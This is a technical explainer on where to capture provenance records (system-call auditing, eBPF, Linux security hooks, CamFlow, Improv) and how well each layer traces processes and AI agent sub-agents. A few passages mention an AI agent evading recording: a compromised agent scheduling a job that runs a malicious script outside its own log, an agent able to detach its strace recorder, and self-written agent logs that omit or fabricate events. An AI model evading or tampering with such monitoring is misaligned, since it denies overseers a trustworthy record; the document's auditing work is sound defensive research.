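# Where to record provenance: kernel hooks, system calls or application instrumentation, for processes and for AI agents

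## What has to be recorded when a process or an AI agent starts another?

In computing, provenance is the record of where data came from and what happened to it. The word comes from the art world, where it meant the papers that trace a work's origin and successive owners (Pasquier, Moyer et al., *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*, 2017). The record also covers programs, including which program wrote a file, what that program had read beforehand, and what started it. Security analysts use such records to trace a break-in to its cause, and scientists use them to find out why a computation's results can't be reproduced.

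AI agents make that record harder to keep. An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next action, such as running a command or editing a file, and other software carries it out. An agent can also hand parts of a job to other agents, called sub-agents. If a file is damaged during such a run, its owner will want to know which agent damaged it and what started that agent. How much the owner can find out depends on the *capture layer*, the place in the system where a recorder observes events and turns them into provenance records.

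### Processes and the kernel

A process is a running program with its own memory, open files and identifying number, called the process ID (PID). Running the same program twice creates two processes.

The kernel is the core of the operating system. It allocates processor time and memory and controls the disk and the network. Ordinary programs run outside the kernel, in user space, and reach files, devices and other processes only through it.

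A system call is a request from a program to the kernel, for example to open a file or start a process. According to the Ubuntu manual page *syscalls*, programs usually make system calls through a short wrapper function in a library.

A kernel object is the kernel's data structure for a process, file, network socket or pipe between two programs. An object is distinct from its name, because two file names can refer to the same file object, and a name can later refer to a different file.

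A process duplicates itself with the fork system call. The copy, called the child, gets its own PID and memory, and the kernel records which process was its parent. According to *fork(2)* in the Linux man-pages, the child also inherits its parent's open file descriptors, the handles through which a process reads and writes, so it can write to a file that it never opened.

Exec replaces the program running in an existing process with another. The PID stays the same, and "there is no new process" (Ubuntu manpages, *execve*).

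Starting a program therefore usually takes a fork followed by an exec, and a recorder has to capture both. If a shell started Python and the recorder captured only the fork, an analyst would see a second copy of the shell instead of Python. The exec shows that Python ran, but without the fork the analyst would have to work out its parent by other means.

### Provenance graphs, and two meanings of "agent"

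A *provenance graph* connects such events. Its nodes stand for processes, files, sockets and other objects, and its edges show what started, read or wrote what. Much of the vocabulary comes from PROV, a general model of provenance set out in *PROV-DM* (2013) by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body.

PROV has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file with particular contents. An *activity* takes place over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another agent does. Pasquier and colleagues, whose CamFlow system records provenance inside the Linux kernel, apply these types to an operating system. Files, messages and network packets are entities, processes are activities, and the users or groups on whose behalf the processes run are agents. When a user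 runs a program that turns one file into another, the provenance record shows that the process *used* the input file and *was associated with* the user, and that the output file *was generated by* the process.

Because an entity has "fixed aspects", a file that changes becomes a new entity, and recorders imitate this by giving a changed object a new version node. Without versions, a process that read a file and then wrote to it would create a loop in the graph, with the file depending on the process and the process on the file, and nobody could tell which state came first. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which describes a kernel-level recorder for AI agents, applies the same idea to exec. The process remains, and the graph gains a version node for the newly loaded program.

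A path through the graph does not prove that data travelled along it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it. The activity used the paint and generated a picture, but the picture does not derive from the paint. Similarly, if a process reads a password file and later writes a log, the reads and writes alone do not show whether any of the password went into the log.

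In PROV, an "agent" can be a person, an organisation or, under the subtype SoftwareAgent, any running software. That subtype covers AI agents, but it also covers grammar checkers, which W3C gives as an example of an agent. In a graph built from kernel events, the agent node will often be just a user account. *Agent libOS* (2026) lists an extension called PROV-AGENT, which adapts the model to workflows that AI agents carry out.

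Two narrower terms avoid the confusion. An *agent instance* is one running AI agent with its own context and task, and it need not be an operating-system process. A *spawn edge* is a record that one process or agent instance started another. Unlike PROV's delegation relation, a spawn edge does not imply that the parent keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

### From the application down to the kernel

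When a Python script opens a file for writing, it calls a function in Python's libraries, which calls a wrapper in the system's C library, which makes the system call. The kernel runs its ordinary permission checks and then calls an *LSM hook*, where a Linux Security Module, an add-on that enforces access rules, can allow or refuse the operation. *Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, describes hooks at critical points in the kernel code and security fields attached to the kernel's structures for processes, files, sockets and messages. A recorder can use the same hooks and fields to record which operation is performed on which object.

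As a request passes from the script to the kernel, it becomes more specific but no longer shows what it is for. In the script, the request is to "save the test report". At the system call, it is only a path and some flags, and at the kernel hook, it concerns one particular kernel object.

An AI agent adds its own parts to this stack. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical agent into a control loop, a language-model backend and a tool-execution framework. The *orchestrator* is the program that runs the loop, creates sub-agents and passes on tool calls. It is an ordinary application at the top of the stack. The backend, or *model runtime*, is the server that computes the model's responses. It can run on the same machine, but if a provider hosts it elsewhere, the local kernel handles only a network connection, which is normally encrypted.

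The *tool executor* carries out the tool calls, turning a model's request into system calls. It may be a function inside the orchestrator, a separate process, a sandbox or a server on another machine. The *host kernel* lies beneath all the software running on a single host.

A sub-agent may share its parent's process, as Wong and Chen point out in *ExecWeave* (2026). The orchestrator can then create one by setting up a new prompt and message history in memory it already has, with no fork for a kernel recorder to record.

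### Criteria for comparing capture layers

*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of recording kernel activity by portability, efficiency, visibility, safety and robustness. A recorder could do well on all five and still produce a log that doesn't identify any agents, so a comparison that includes agents needs somewhat different criteria.

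*Completeness* is the share of relevant events and information flows that a layer can observe. Each layer misses different ones. Once two processes share memory, one can pass data to the other without a further system call, so a recorder at the system-call boundary misses the transfer. Application logs have other gaps. Bao and colleagues describe a compromised agent that adds an entry to the system's job scheduler. An hour later the scheduler, which is not a descendant of the agent, runs a malicious script. The agent framework's log shows that the entry was added but not that the script ran.

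*Event loss* concerns events that the layer did observe but that never reached the stored record, for instance because they arrived faster than the recorder could save them. Houssel and colleagues estimate it by running a workload whose true event count they know:

loss (%) = (1 − events recorded ÷ events expected) × 100

If a test creates 50,000 processes and the log holds 45,000 of them, the loss is 10%. This figure can include both events the recorder dropped and events it never watched for, so a high loss may partly reflect poor completeness.

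*Semantic richness* is how fully a record identifies the task, request or agent that an event served. Kernel records are poor in it. Wong and Chen note that a PID does not show whether the process belongs to a root agent, a sub-agent, a tool or unrelated work that happened to run at the same time. Application records are much richer, but they contain declarations, and a declared command does not prove that the corresponding process ran.

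The *verdict* is whether the kernel allowed an operation and it took place. A recorder that writes its entry when a system call begins will log attempts that the kernel then refuses. Houssel and colleagues insist that a provenance graph contain only what actually occurred, though they grant that refused attempts are useful for seeing what an attacker tried. PROV's past-tense relations are consistent with this, since a refused write generated nothing. Agent logs have a similar problem, because an entry made when the model requests a tool call records the request and not its result.

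*Overhead* is the extra work that recording adds, and studies measure it differently. Houssel and colleagues report extra processor time relative to an unrecorded run, while Bao and colleagues report the increase in time to completion. These percentages are not directly comparable, because an agent that spends minutes waiting for a remote model can use much more processor time without finishing noticeably later. Storage also matters, as does the risk that a faulty recorder crashes the kernel, which Houssel and colleagues score separately as safety.

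A kernel recorder's portability is how easily it moves between kernel versions. The portability of an application-level recorder depends more on frameworks and providers. Wong and Chen built specialised integrations for Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and several other products, and each exposes a different subset of the evidence.

The remaining criterion is *whether the recorded program controls the recorder*. An application that writes its own log can leave things out or make things up, through a bug or because an attacker has taken it over. Kernel recorders are better protected because, by default, only privileged users can load a kernel module or an eBPF program (a small, verified program that Linux runs inside the kernel when a chosen event occurs).

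Even a recorder that captures low-level events can be open to tampering by the agent it records. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes experiments in which a coding agent and its recorder ran in the same container, an isolated environment that shares the host's kernel. The recorder was strace, a tool that follows a program's system calls. In principle, a malicious agent could have used the tracing facility that strace relies on to detach strace or interfere with it. The experiments were run on the assumption that no agent did so.

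### Two sub-agents and one command

Suppose that an orchestrator runs as process 400 and holds a root agent, A. A creates two sub-agents, B and C, each with its own task and message history, and both live inside process 400 as well. At nearly the same time B and C each request the same shell command:

`python3 report.py; echo done`

The tool executor here is a function inside the orchestrator, and it starts one shell for each request. Each shell then forks, the child execs Python, and Python writes a file under a name that the script makes up. Apart from the second sub-agent, this resembles a case that Wong and Chen use to introduce the problem. Without the `echo` left to run, the shell might exec Python directly instead of forking first, and there would be one process fewer because Python would take over the shell's own.

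The orchestrator's log of this run has four entries:

- A created B.
- A created C.
- B called the shell tool with the command above.
- C called the shell tool with the command above.

It contains no PIDs, and neither Python nor the files appear in it except as text in the command.

A kernel record of the same run also has four creations, and they are different ones:

- Process 400 created process 501, a shell.
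- Process 400 created process 502, a shell.
- Process 501 created process 503, which became Python.
- Process 502 created process 504, which became Python.

The kernel record also shows which Python process wrote which file. It doesn't show the agents, because creating B and C changed only the memory of process 400. Following the parent processes up from either file leads to process 400, but not to a particular agent. The command text is the same in both branches, and the start times are too close together to distinguish the branches.

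The records lack a *join key*, an identifier that appears in both layers' records and would match B's tool call to one shell and C's to the other without guessing.

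## What does a record of system calls show, and what does it leave out?

A record of a system call gives the call's name or number, its arguments, the process that made it and the value the kernel returned. In the example of the two sub-agents, these records connect shell 501 to Python process 503, and the Python process to the file it wrote. But a single call carries little context, so a recorder has to work out from other calls, or from the kernel, which file or process a number refers to.

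### Three ways to record a call

The oldest method uses *ptrace*, a system call that lets one process monitor another. The traced process stops whenever it enters or leaves a system call, and the tracer reads the arguments or the result before letting it continue. strace, the recorder in the coding-agent experiments, works this way. Stopping and switching between processes makes ptrace slow, and Houssel and colleagues add that it misses lower-level events such as network packets. A process can also have only one tracer at a time, so a recorder can't attach to a process that already has one. But ptrace needs no access to the host, and Houssel and colleagues consider it the only option in a serverless container, where customers supply code but don't control the machine.

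The Linux audit system records system calls inside the kernel, using rules an administrator sets to select which calls to record. When a call matches a rule, the kernel sends a description of it through Netlink, a channel between the kernel and user space, to a background program, *auditd*, which writes it to a log file (Ma, Zhai and colleagues, *Kernel-Supported Cost-Effective Audit Logging for Causality Tracking*, 2018). Security certification shaped much of the system's design. SUSE's *Understanding Linux audit* lists an audit framework as an important requirement under Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying secure products. *SoK* (Inam, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey of provenance-based auditing, also attributes the system's ability to log failed access attempts to Common Criteria.

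Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files* has an example of a failed attempt. A user runs `cat` on the configuration file of the SSH server, which handles remote logins, and the kernel refuses. The log then contains four records with the same event number:

- SYSCALL gives the process and parent PIDs, the program, and the result, −13, which is the code for "permission denied".
- CWD gives the directory in which the user was working.
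- PATH gives the file's name and its inode number, which identifies the file within its file system.
- PROCTITLE gives the command line, in hexadecimal.

The file name appears in the PATH record but not among the arguments in the SYSCALL record, where the first argument is only a memory address. Grubb (2008) explained in *What does each audit record field mean?* that the argument fields are plain integers and that audit does not follow the addresses in them.

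With eBPF, a recorder attaches programs to *tracepoints*, places in the kernel code that developers have set aside for this purpose. System calls have tracepoints at entry and exit. A program at entry can read the arguments and one at exit can read the result, so a recorder needs both to capture only successful operations along with their arguments. eAudit, a recorder from 2024, covers 81 system calls through tracepoints. It produces a stream of calls and arguments, from which other software can build the graph.

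### From four calls to a graph

SPADE is open-source software that builds provenance graphs from audit logs and other sources. It takes its vocabulary from the *Open Provenance Model*, a forerunner of PROV that calls files and other data "artifacts". Edges in this model run from effect to cause, so a file points to the process that wrote it and a child process points to its parent.

Suppose shell 501 starts Python, which writes 120 bytes to `out.txt`. The shell creates the child process with `clone`, the general Linux call for creating processes, which the C library uses to implement `fork`.

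| Call | Main facts in the audit log | What a SPADE-style graph gains |
|---|---|---|
| 501 calls `clone` | Caller 501, result 503 | A process node for 503, with a *wasTriggeredBy* edge to 501 |
| 503 calls `execve` | PID 503, path of Python, command line | A new node for 503 as Python, with an edge to the old one and *used* edges to the program's files |
| 503 calls `openat` | PID 503, the path `out.txt`, result 3 | A file node for `out.txt`, with an edge to 503 |
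| 503 calls `write` | PID 503, descriptor 3, result 120 | A *wasGeneratedBy* edge from `out.txt` to 503 |

The `write` takes more work than the table suggests, because its record identifies the file by descriptor 3 instead of a path. `openat` returned that number, which has meaning only inside process 503, so the software has to remember the `openat` call to draw the last edge. *TRACE* (Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues, 2021) describes a recorder that uses auditd and SPADE and keeps its own copy of the kernel's descriptor table to make these connections. The recorder has to update the copy every time a process opens, closes, duplicates or inherits a descriptor.

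In *ProvMark*, Chan, Cheney and colleagues (2019) tested which system calls appear in SPADE's graphs. For each call, they compiled a small program with and without it, recorded both versions and subtracted one graph from the other. SPADE version 2 recorded all four calls in the table. It added nothing to the graph for `pipe`, which creates a channel between programs, or for `dup`, which duplicates a file descriptor, although a `dup` could affect how SPADE interpreted later calls.

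SPADE's default audit rules also covered only successful calls, although audit itself can log failed ones. If an ordinary user tried and failed to replace the system's password file, SPADE did not record the attempt. An investigator looking for attempted attacks would have to change the default rules.

### Calls without context

A copy of the descriptor table is correct only if the recorder has captured every call that changed the original. If a program opened a log file before recording began, its later writes might refer to descriptor 7 with no `openat` to show which file that was. Similarly, a child process's record includes its parent's PID, but if the parent started before the recorder did, the recording may not show what program the parent was running.

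Kimm, Mishra and Sekar, in *Minding the Gap* (2026), looked for such gaps in data from Transparent Computing, a research programme run by the US defence agency DARPA. They used the data TRACE collected in Engagement 5, the programme's last exercise, and considered this data the most complete of the programme's releases.

| Gap in the Engagement 5 data | Number |
|---|---|
| Unknown files | 158,850 |
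| Unknown processes | 11,600 |
| Files with no recorded operation | 2,851,321 |
| Pipes with no recorded operation (included in the row above) | 2,557,416 |
| Pipes with only reads or only writes | 87,313 |

Over 75% of the files in the data had no recorded operation. This is strange, since a file usually appears in a system-call log only because some process did something with it. About 90% of the files with no recorded operation were pipes.

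Pipes are hard to follow because they have no path. To run `python3 report.py | sort`, the shell creates a pipe and gets two descriptors, perhaps 3 for reading and 4 for writing. Before Python starts, its process duplicates the writing end onto descriptor 1, the standard output. The process that will run `sort` duplicates the reading end onto descriptor 0, the standard input. Python then writes to 1 and `sort` reads from 0, so neither uses the descriptor numbers the shell received.

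TRACE used descriptors to identify pipes, so it had to follow each of these changes. Kimm and colleagues list several ways this can go wrong: `dup` has more than one version, `fcntl` can do the same job, some descriptors close automatically at an exec, and a record of any of these events can go missing. After one mistake, the two ends of the pipe have different names, and the flow of data from Python to `sort` disappears from the graph.

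The pipe figures are therefore stronger evidence against one way of naming objects than against recording provenance from system calls. They may also include pipes that a program created but never used. Kimm and colleagues count unknown files and processes but give no totals, so error rates for these cannot be calculated.

Bad naming can also create false connections. Suppose one user logs in remotely and gets the terminal device `/dev/pts/4`, and a program prints to it. After that user logs out, a second user gets a terminal with the same name and types a command. If the graph has a single node for `/dev/pts/4`, it contains a path from the first user's program to the second user's, though no data passed between them. Kimm and colleagues counted about 4 billion possible paths through such devices. These false paths were a small share of the trillions in the whole graph, but an investigator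 who follows one still wastes time.

Linux Audit also omits the local address and port of a network connection, which an analyst needs to match records from the two connected machines. Irshad and colleagues wrote a kernel module to supply the missing address and port.

A record of system calls also misses activity that happens inside a process. During the first DARPA exercise, a malicious website took control of Firefox by changing its memory. TRACE recorded that Firefox had allocated executable memory, which was suspicious, but it did not record the takeover. Memory-mapped files and asynchronous input and output are also poorly represented, because once a program has set them up, it can move data without a separate read or write call for each transfer.

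Data is especially hard to trace through a process that serves many requests. *SPADE* (Gehani, 2022) gives the example of a single-process web server that reads three files and sends data to three clients. The graph can't show which client received which file, so each reply appears to depend on everything the server had read up to then. The same problem arises when an orchestrator runs two sub-agents, B and C, in one process, because data it read for B will appear to have influenced what it later wrote for C.

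### Children that appear before their creation

Logs from machines with several processor cores often list effects before their causes, so a graph builder that reads from top to bottom can't assume that causes come first. Each core produces its own events, which the kernel buffers and a user-space program later collects and sorts by time. This sorting can get the order wrong because the cores' clocks don't agree exactly, and some audit sources give times only to the millisecond. Kimm and colleagues saw clock differences of a hundred nanoseconds or more while working on eAudit.

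`clone` is especially prone to this problem because it returns twice, once in the parent and once in the child. Process 503 can start running on one core and make its first system calls before the parent's `clone` finishes on another. If the builder reads those calls first, it has no node for 503 and no parent to attach it to. It may then create an orphan node, and anything 503 does can't be traced back to the process that started it.

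System calls can be logged out of order for reasons other than clocks. Linux Audit records a call when it finishes, and a parent that uses `vfork`, a variant of `fork`, has to wait until its child exits or loads a new program. The child's calls therefore reach the log before the `vfork` call that created it. When Chan and colleagues tested `vfork`, SPADE drew the child as a node with no connection to its parent.

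In Engagement 5, Kimm and colleagues often found events for a process after the record of its exit, though they did not count them. Many audit sources number their events to help with sorting, but the software that builds the graph doesn't always use the numbers.

### Repairing the record from kernel state

The kernel must track which file each descriptor refers to in order to carry out a write, even if that information is missing from the log. Kimm and colleagues use this in Improv, an extension of eAudit that fills gaps in the log while the machine is still running. It needs no changes to the kernel.

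Improv first gives each file, pipe or socket a stable identifier. At every system call, an eBPF program computes this 64-bit identifier from kernel data such as the object's inode number and device. Because the identifier depends on the object and not the descriptor, both ends of a pipe get the same one, and Improv can ignore `dup`, which only creates another descriptor for the same object.

To find missing names, Improv's user-space program reads `/proc`, a directory where Linux provides information about running processes. For example, if process 503 writes to descriptor 3 and that descriptor is unknown, Improv gets the path from `/proc/503/fd/3`. For an unknown process, it looks up the program, the command line and the parent. If the process has already ended, Improv adds a placeholder, which keeps the graph connected without guessing what the process was.

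To order events, the eBPF program takes a number from a single counter shared by all cores. Improv also matches the two sides of each `clone`, and does not add the child to the graph until the parent's side has arrived. It limits how long it waits, in case the missing side never arrives.

Kimm and colleagues ran Improv alongside plain eAudit on an already busy machine. In a test of basic file and process operations, with about 52,000 successful calls, eAudit failed to identify 75 of 190 processes and 91 of 2,561 objects, and its record had 1,560 events out of order. Improv's record had none of these problems.

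They then tried three larger workloads: a search through a directory tree, a web server and a database. eAudit failed to identify 61% to 64% of the processes, most of which had probably been running before it started. About 2.2 million of 62.7 million events were out of order. Improv put all of these in the correct order, identified every process and failed on only five objects, which were too short-lived to look up.

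The recorder's processor time rose from 3.1% to 5.5% of the time the workloads used, and the workloads took only slightly longer.

These results are good, but they don't show that Improv would have repaired the DARPA Engagement 5 data. The kernel state that could explain an old log is gone by the time anyone studies it, and that data came from auditd, not eAudit. The evaluation also counts how many references Improv resolved but doesn't check them against known correct answers. Some could be wrong, because a lookup happens slightly after the event, when a program may already have closed descriptor 3 and reused the number for another file.

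The three larger workloads involved only 90 to 109 processes each, so they are weak evidence about a machine that starts thousands of short-lived commands, as a busy tool executor might. Such commands would need fewer lookups because the recorder would normally capture their creation. But if it missed one, the process could easily exit before Improv looked it up.

Kimm and colleagues propose giving a terminal's input and output separate names, so that text printed on a screen no longer appears to flow into what someone later types. In remote sessions, they would also replace the terminal with the client's network address. Both ideas seem sensible, but the evaluation does not measure how many false connections they remove.

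### When the recorded argument is not the one the kernel used

A program that opens a file passes the kernel the address where the file's name is stored in the program's memory, and the kernel copies the name from there. A recorder at the call's entry has to read the same memory separately. If the name changes between the two reads, the record will name a different file from the one the kernel opens.

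Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 take at least one address of this kind. Most provenance recorders don't store the data passed to `write`, so a change to that data would not alter the graph. But `openat` takes the address of the file name, and a wrong name would put the wrong file in the graph. LSM hooks largely avoid this problem because they run after the kernel has made its copy.

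### Why system calls remain popular

Even so, most provenance systems record system calls. In 2018 Ma and colleagues called Linux Audit the most practical and widely used framework of its type. Houssel and colleagues surveyed eight provenance systems in 2026. Four use auditd, and two attach eBPF programs to system calls. The other two, CamFlow and ProvBPF, use LSM hooks and need a patched kernel, which ties them to particular kernel versions.

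Recording system calls is appealing largely because it doesn't require patching anything. auditd uses a facility already in Linux, and the tracepoints for system calls are stable from one version to the next. Analysts also know the calls, and Inam and colleagues warn that records from security hooks may be harder for them to interpret.

System calls also cover every program on the machine, whatever its language, and the recorder doesn't need the program's source code or any changes to the program. This helps when an agent writes a script and runs it a moment later, since nobody could have added logging to the script in advance.

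Irshad and colleagues report that, looking back over all five DARPA exercises, TRACE's data contained enough evidence to detect more than 80% of the attack stages. Some of that evidence may have come from extra instrumentation in Firefox, so the figure is not for system calls alone.

A recorder can cover every program without recording every call, and none of these systems records them all. TRACE began with 47 calls and ended with 66, after the first exercise revealed 12 important omissions. One of its criteria for including a call was that it occurred often enough in normal workloads. This keeps the log small, but an attacker may well use a rare call. Houssel and colleagues found no system-call recorder whose developers had checked that their chosen set was enough for a complete graph.

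## What changes when the recorder sits at Linux security hooks?

A recorder at a Linux security hook receives the kernel object itself, so it doesn't have to interpret descriptor numbers. When Python process 503 writes to `out.txt`, the kernel calls the `file_permission` hook and passes it the open file, even if the recorder started after Python opened the file. A program also can't mislead the recorder by changing a file name in its own memory.

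Linux developers designed the hooks for access control. SELinux and AppArmor, two widely used security modules, use them to enforce rules that ordinary users can't override. As Pasquier and colleagues explain, the kernel calls some hooks when it creates an object and others when a program tries to use it, so a provenance recorder can give each object an identity at creation and then log what programs do with it.

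Several system calls can lead to the same hook. For example, `read` and `pread64` both read from a file, but `pread64` starts from a chosen position. A system-call recorder has to handle both and should produce equivalent records, while a recorder at the hook gets the same check on the same file either way. The hook recorder also has fewer points to cover, since Houssel and colleagues count 265 LSM hooks in Linux 6.14, compared with 407 system calls, but its records don't show which call the program made.

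### From PASS to Linux Provenance Modules

PASS, from 2006, was one of the first systems to record provenance for a whole machine. Its developers added recording code to the virtual file system, the layer through which Linux accesses every type of file system, instead of using the security hooks. Their changes spread to many parts of the kernel. Pasquier and colleagues, two of whom had helped build PASS and a later system, estimate that the second version of PASS took over two years and several dozen person-months. About a third of that effort went into moving to a newer kernel.

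Hi-Fi, from 2012, was the first recorder to use LSM hooks. It recorded memory, messages between programs and network packets as separate objects, while earlier systems mostly recorded them as operations on file descriptors. But Hi-Fi could not run alongside another security module, so anyone who installed it had to give up SELinux or AppArmor.

Linux Provenance Modules (LPM), from 2015, removed that restriction by duplicating the hook framework. In *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, Bates, Tian and colleagues describe a kernel patch with over 170 provenance hooks, each directly after a security hook. The kernel calls a provenance hook only after the security module has allowed the operation. To move Hi-Fi onto LPM, they changed 723 of Hi-Fi's 1,566 lines of code, then added another 728, partly to give files version numbers and to record the addresses of remote machines.

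### Why the verdict matters

Suppose process 503 tries to read the system's password file, SELinux denies the read, and the process then sends data over the network. If the recorder had logged the read before SELinux denied it, the graph would contain a path from the password file to the network, and an investigator might conclude that passwords had left the machine.

LPM avoids this by recording only after authorisation, so it has no record of refused attempts. Bates and colleagues accept this, arguing that a refusal isn't provenance because it doesn't describe any processed data, and that it belongs in SELinux's log. An investigator who wants to know what an attacker tried therefore needs both logs.

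An operation can still fail after the security hook permits it. *Verifying the Reliability of Operating System-Level Information Flow Control in Linux* (Georget, Jaume and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual order of steps in a system call: the kernel makes its basic checks, calls the security hooks, carries out the operation and returns. A write can pass the hook and then fail because the disk is full. The hook-based record would still contain the write, whereas the return value in a system-call record would show the failure. Houssel and colleagues credit LSM hooks with capturing the verdict from a single attachment point. This is right for refusals by security modules, but it leaves out errors after the hook.

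LPM also blocks any operation it fails to record. This prevents attackers from exhausting the recorder's resources to act unobserved, but it also means that exhausting those resources can halt the whole machine.

### How CamFlow records an operation

CamFlow uses the kernel's existing security hooks instead of adding a parallel set. It works in four steps:

1. When the kernel creates an object, CamFlow attaches a block of its own data to it, including a version number.
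2. When a program tries to use the object, the kernel runs its ordinary permission checks and then calls the security modules in a fixed order, with CamFlow last. If an earlier module refuses, the call fails at once and CamFlow records nothing.
3. CamFlow checks whether its settings ask for a record of this object and this type of event.
4. If they do, CamFlow writes a record to a relay buffer in kernel memory. A user-space program, `camflowd`, reads the buffer and saves the record or sends it elsewhere.

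The second step depends on correct configuration. Bates and colleagues had considered running several modules in sequence and rejected it, because a recorder that runs during authorisation can't reliably determine the final decision. Running CamFlow last solves this problem, but an administrator has to keep it last. Linux 5.1 changed how modules combine, and the instructions on CamFlow's project page now include checking that its entry is at the end of the kernel's list of modules. If another module ran after it, CamFlow could record an operation that the kernel then refused.

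`camflowd` creates events when it reads and writes, so CamFlow marks it as *opaque* and ignores what it does. Otherwise, each saved record would produce another. The relay buffer can also lose events under heavy load. The sample configuration sets the buffer to 8 MiB, and a command reports how many events CamFlow has dropped.

CamFlow captures outgoing packets through NetFilter, the Linux framework for processing network packets, because LSM has a hook only for incoming ones. CamFlow identifies each packet by its addresses, ports, protocol and sequence numbers, which normally stay the same in transit, so the sending and receiving machines can match their records. Linux Audit could not support this matching without an extra kernel module. Matching takes more work if a router rewrites the addresses, as many home and office routers do.

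CamFlow creates a new version of an object whenever information flows into it, to keep the graph free of loops. With compression on, it adds a version only when needed to prevent a loop, and it merges repeated events, so a process's three reads of the same file become one edge. The compressed graph still shows where data came from, but a security investigator may also want to know how often and when the process read the file.

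### What one open call produces

Suppose Python opens a new file, `/srv/reports/out.txt`, for writing. The program makes one system call, but the kernel must also check that it may search each directory on the way. In *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers*, Lim, Stelea and colleagues list the hooks that a successful `open` triggers. Combined with the events that Pasquier and colleagues describe, they give roughly this sequence:

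| What the kernel checks | Hook | What CamFlow can record |
|---|---|---|
| Access to `/`, `srv` and `reports` | `inode_permission`, once for each directory | A permission event for each directory |
| Creation of `out.txt` | `inode_create` | A create event |
| The open itself | `file_open` | An open event, with permission events for the file |

The overhead of recording an open grows with the depth of the path. If each hook call adds the same overhead *C* and the path has *N* directories, an ordinary open adds at least *C* × (*N* + 1). Here, that means four hook calls, plus the extra ones for creating the file.

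The permission events show what the program could do with an object, not that any data moved. Lim and colleagues still consider the directory checks worth keeping because they can reveal a program searching the disk for sensitive files. CamFlow's sample configuration leaves directories out.

### Selective capture

CamFlow can record everything except opaque objects, or only the files, programs, users, containers or network addresses that its user selects. The `propagate` setting makes it follow information from a selected object to whatever receives it, and onwards from there. Users can also filter out types of node and edge. In a test that downloaded one web page with `wget`, leaving out directories and permission events cut the output by 20%, from 12.45 to 9.98 kB per run.

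Anything the recorder leaves out can't be recovered later, so the right selection depends on what someone will later want to know. Pasquier and colleagues note that tracing where a file's contents came from requires every flow into the file, while tracing where a secret went requires every flow out of it. `propagate` follows data outwards, so it suits tracing a leaked secret.

The owner of a damaged file has the opposite problem, because following data outwards from that file would not reveal who had damaged it. Propagating from the orchestrator, process 400, would work better, because CamFlow would then follow the shells and Python processes that the orchestrator started and the files they wrote. CamFlow could still miss damage by a program that had no contact with the orchestrator.

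With its sample configuration, CamFlow records only selected objects and treats `/usr/bin/bash` as opaque, which means it records no interaction with that file. If shells 501 and 502 were running bash, the graph would not show which program they had loaded.

### CamFlow in 2017 and today

In 2017 Pasquier and colleagues compared how far three recorders altered the Linux kernel, ignoring newly added files:

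| System | Kernel version | Existing files changed | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | 2.6.27 | 87 | 5,100 |
| LPM | 2.6.32 | 74 | 2,294 |
| CamFlow | 4.9.5 | 9 | 2,428 |

CamFlow had at least as many lines of code as LPM, but it changed the kernel in fewer places, so a new kernel version was less likely to conflict with it. Between November 2016 and February 2017, its developers moved it from Linux 4.4 to a test version of 4.10 in a few hours of work. In the largest step, they had to resolve conflicts in eight lines.

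Their overhead measurements from the same year are now mainly of historical interest. Opening and closing a file took 80% longer with CamFlow recording the whole system, though that was only 0.7 microseconds. Starting a process with `fork` took 6% longer and `exec` 3%. Compiling the Linux kernel took 2% longer, and a test that imitated a mail server took 11% longer. The worst result was a 22% drop in throughput for one Redis database operation. Houssel and colleagues measured much higher overheads in 2026, along with heavy event loss.

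As of September 2026, the project page still describes CamFlow as "actively maintained" but warns that its developers have limited resources. The project offers ready-made packages only for Fedora. Houssel and colleagues rate CamFlow as unmaintained and had to test it on Fedora 35, which was released in 2021. Their assessment seems closer to what a new user would find, since the page's example output dates from 2017 and 2020 and its newest listed publication is from 2020. CamFlow also needs a patched kernel, which makes it hard to use on a machine that takes regular kernel updates.

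### Do the hooks cover every flow of information?

A provenance recorder needs a hook for every movement of data, including movements that may not need a fresh permission check. LPM put a provenance hook after each Linux security hook, and Bates and colleagues claimed that this design could collect complete provenance. Earlier researchers had verified that Linux called a security hook before every security-sensitive operation, but they had checked the hooks for access control, not for coverage of every data movement.

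Georget and colleagues tested for this by writing a plug-in for GCC, the compiler that builds Linux. The plug-in turned each system call into a graph of instructions and possible jumps. They marked the instructions that moved data and traced the paths leading to them, treating any path without a hook as a possible gap.

Some of these paths could never run. A path might require a variable to equal 0 and later to be greater than 10, with nothing in between to change it. The plug-in collected such conditions and passed them to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together. If *F* is the set of paths that move data, *H* the set that pass a hook and *I* the set of impossible paths, the hooks cover a system call when

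*F* \ *H* ⊆ *I*

Every path that moves data without passing a hook must be impossible to execute. Loops create infinitely many paths, so the plug-in ignored repeated passes through a loop and dropped any condition on a variable that the loop changed.

The results cover 38 system calls, of which seven had gaps:

| Type of call | Calls without a gap | Calls with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing files | 10 | None |
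| Moving data through pipes without ordinary reads and writes | 0 | `splice`, `tee`, `vmsplice` |
| Network | 6 | `recvmmsg`, `sendmmsg` |
| Creating processes and loading programs | 5 | None |
| Message queues | 2 | `mq_timedreceive`, `mq_timedsend` |
| Memory | 8 | None |

`tee` and the two message-queue calls had no hook, so two processes could pass data through such a queue without triggering one for the transfer. `splice` lacked a hook only when it moved data from one pipe to another.

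These results could be wrong in either direction. The plug-in found the hooks automatically, but finding the instructions that moved data relied on rules of thumb, so Georget and colleagues may have missed some. For three of the memory calls, including `ptrace`, they found possible paths without a hook but judged that no real flow occurred along them. Conversely, a path that the solver fails to rule out may never occur in practice.

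According to Houssel and colleagues, this work covered Linux 4.3 and also found no hooks for unmapping memory or detaching from shared memory. They report that only some of the proposed hooks are now in the standard kernel, but don't say which. Anyone who relies on hooks for complete provenance would have to check these calls in their own kernel version.

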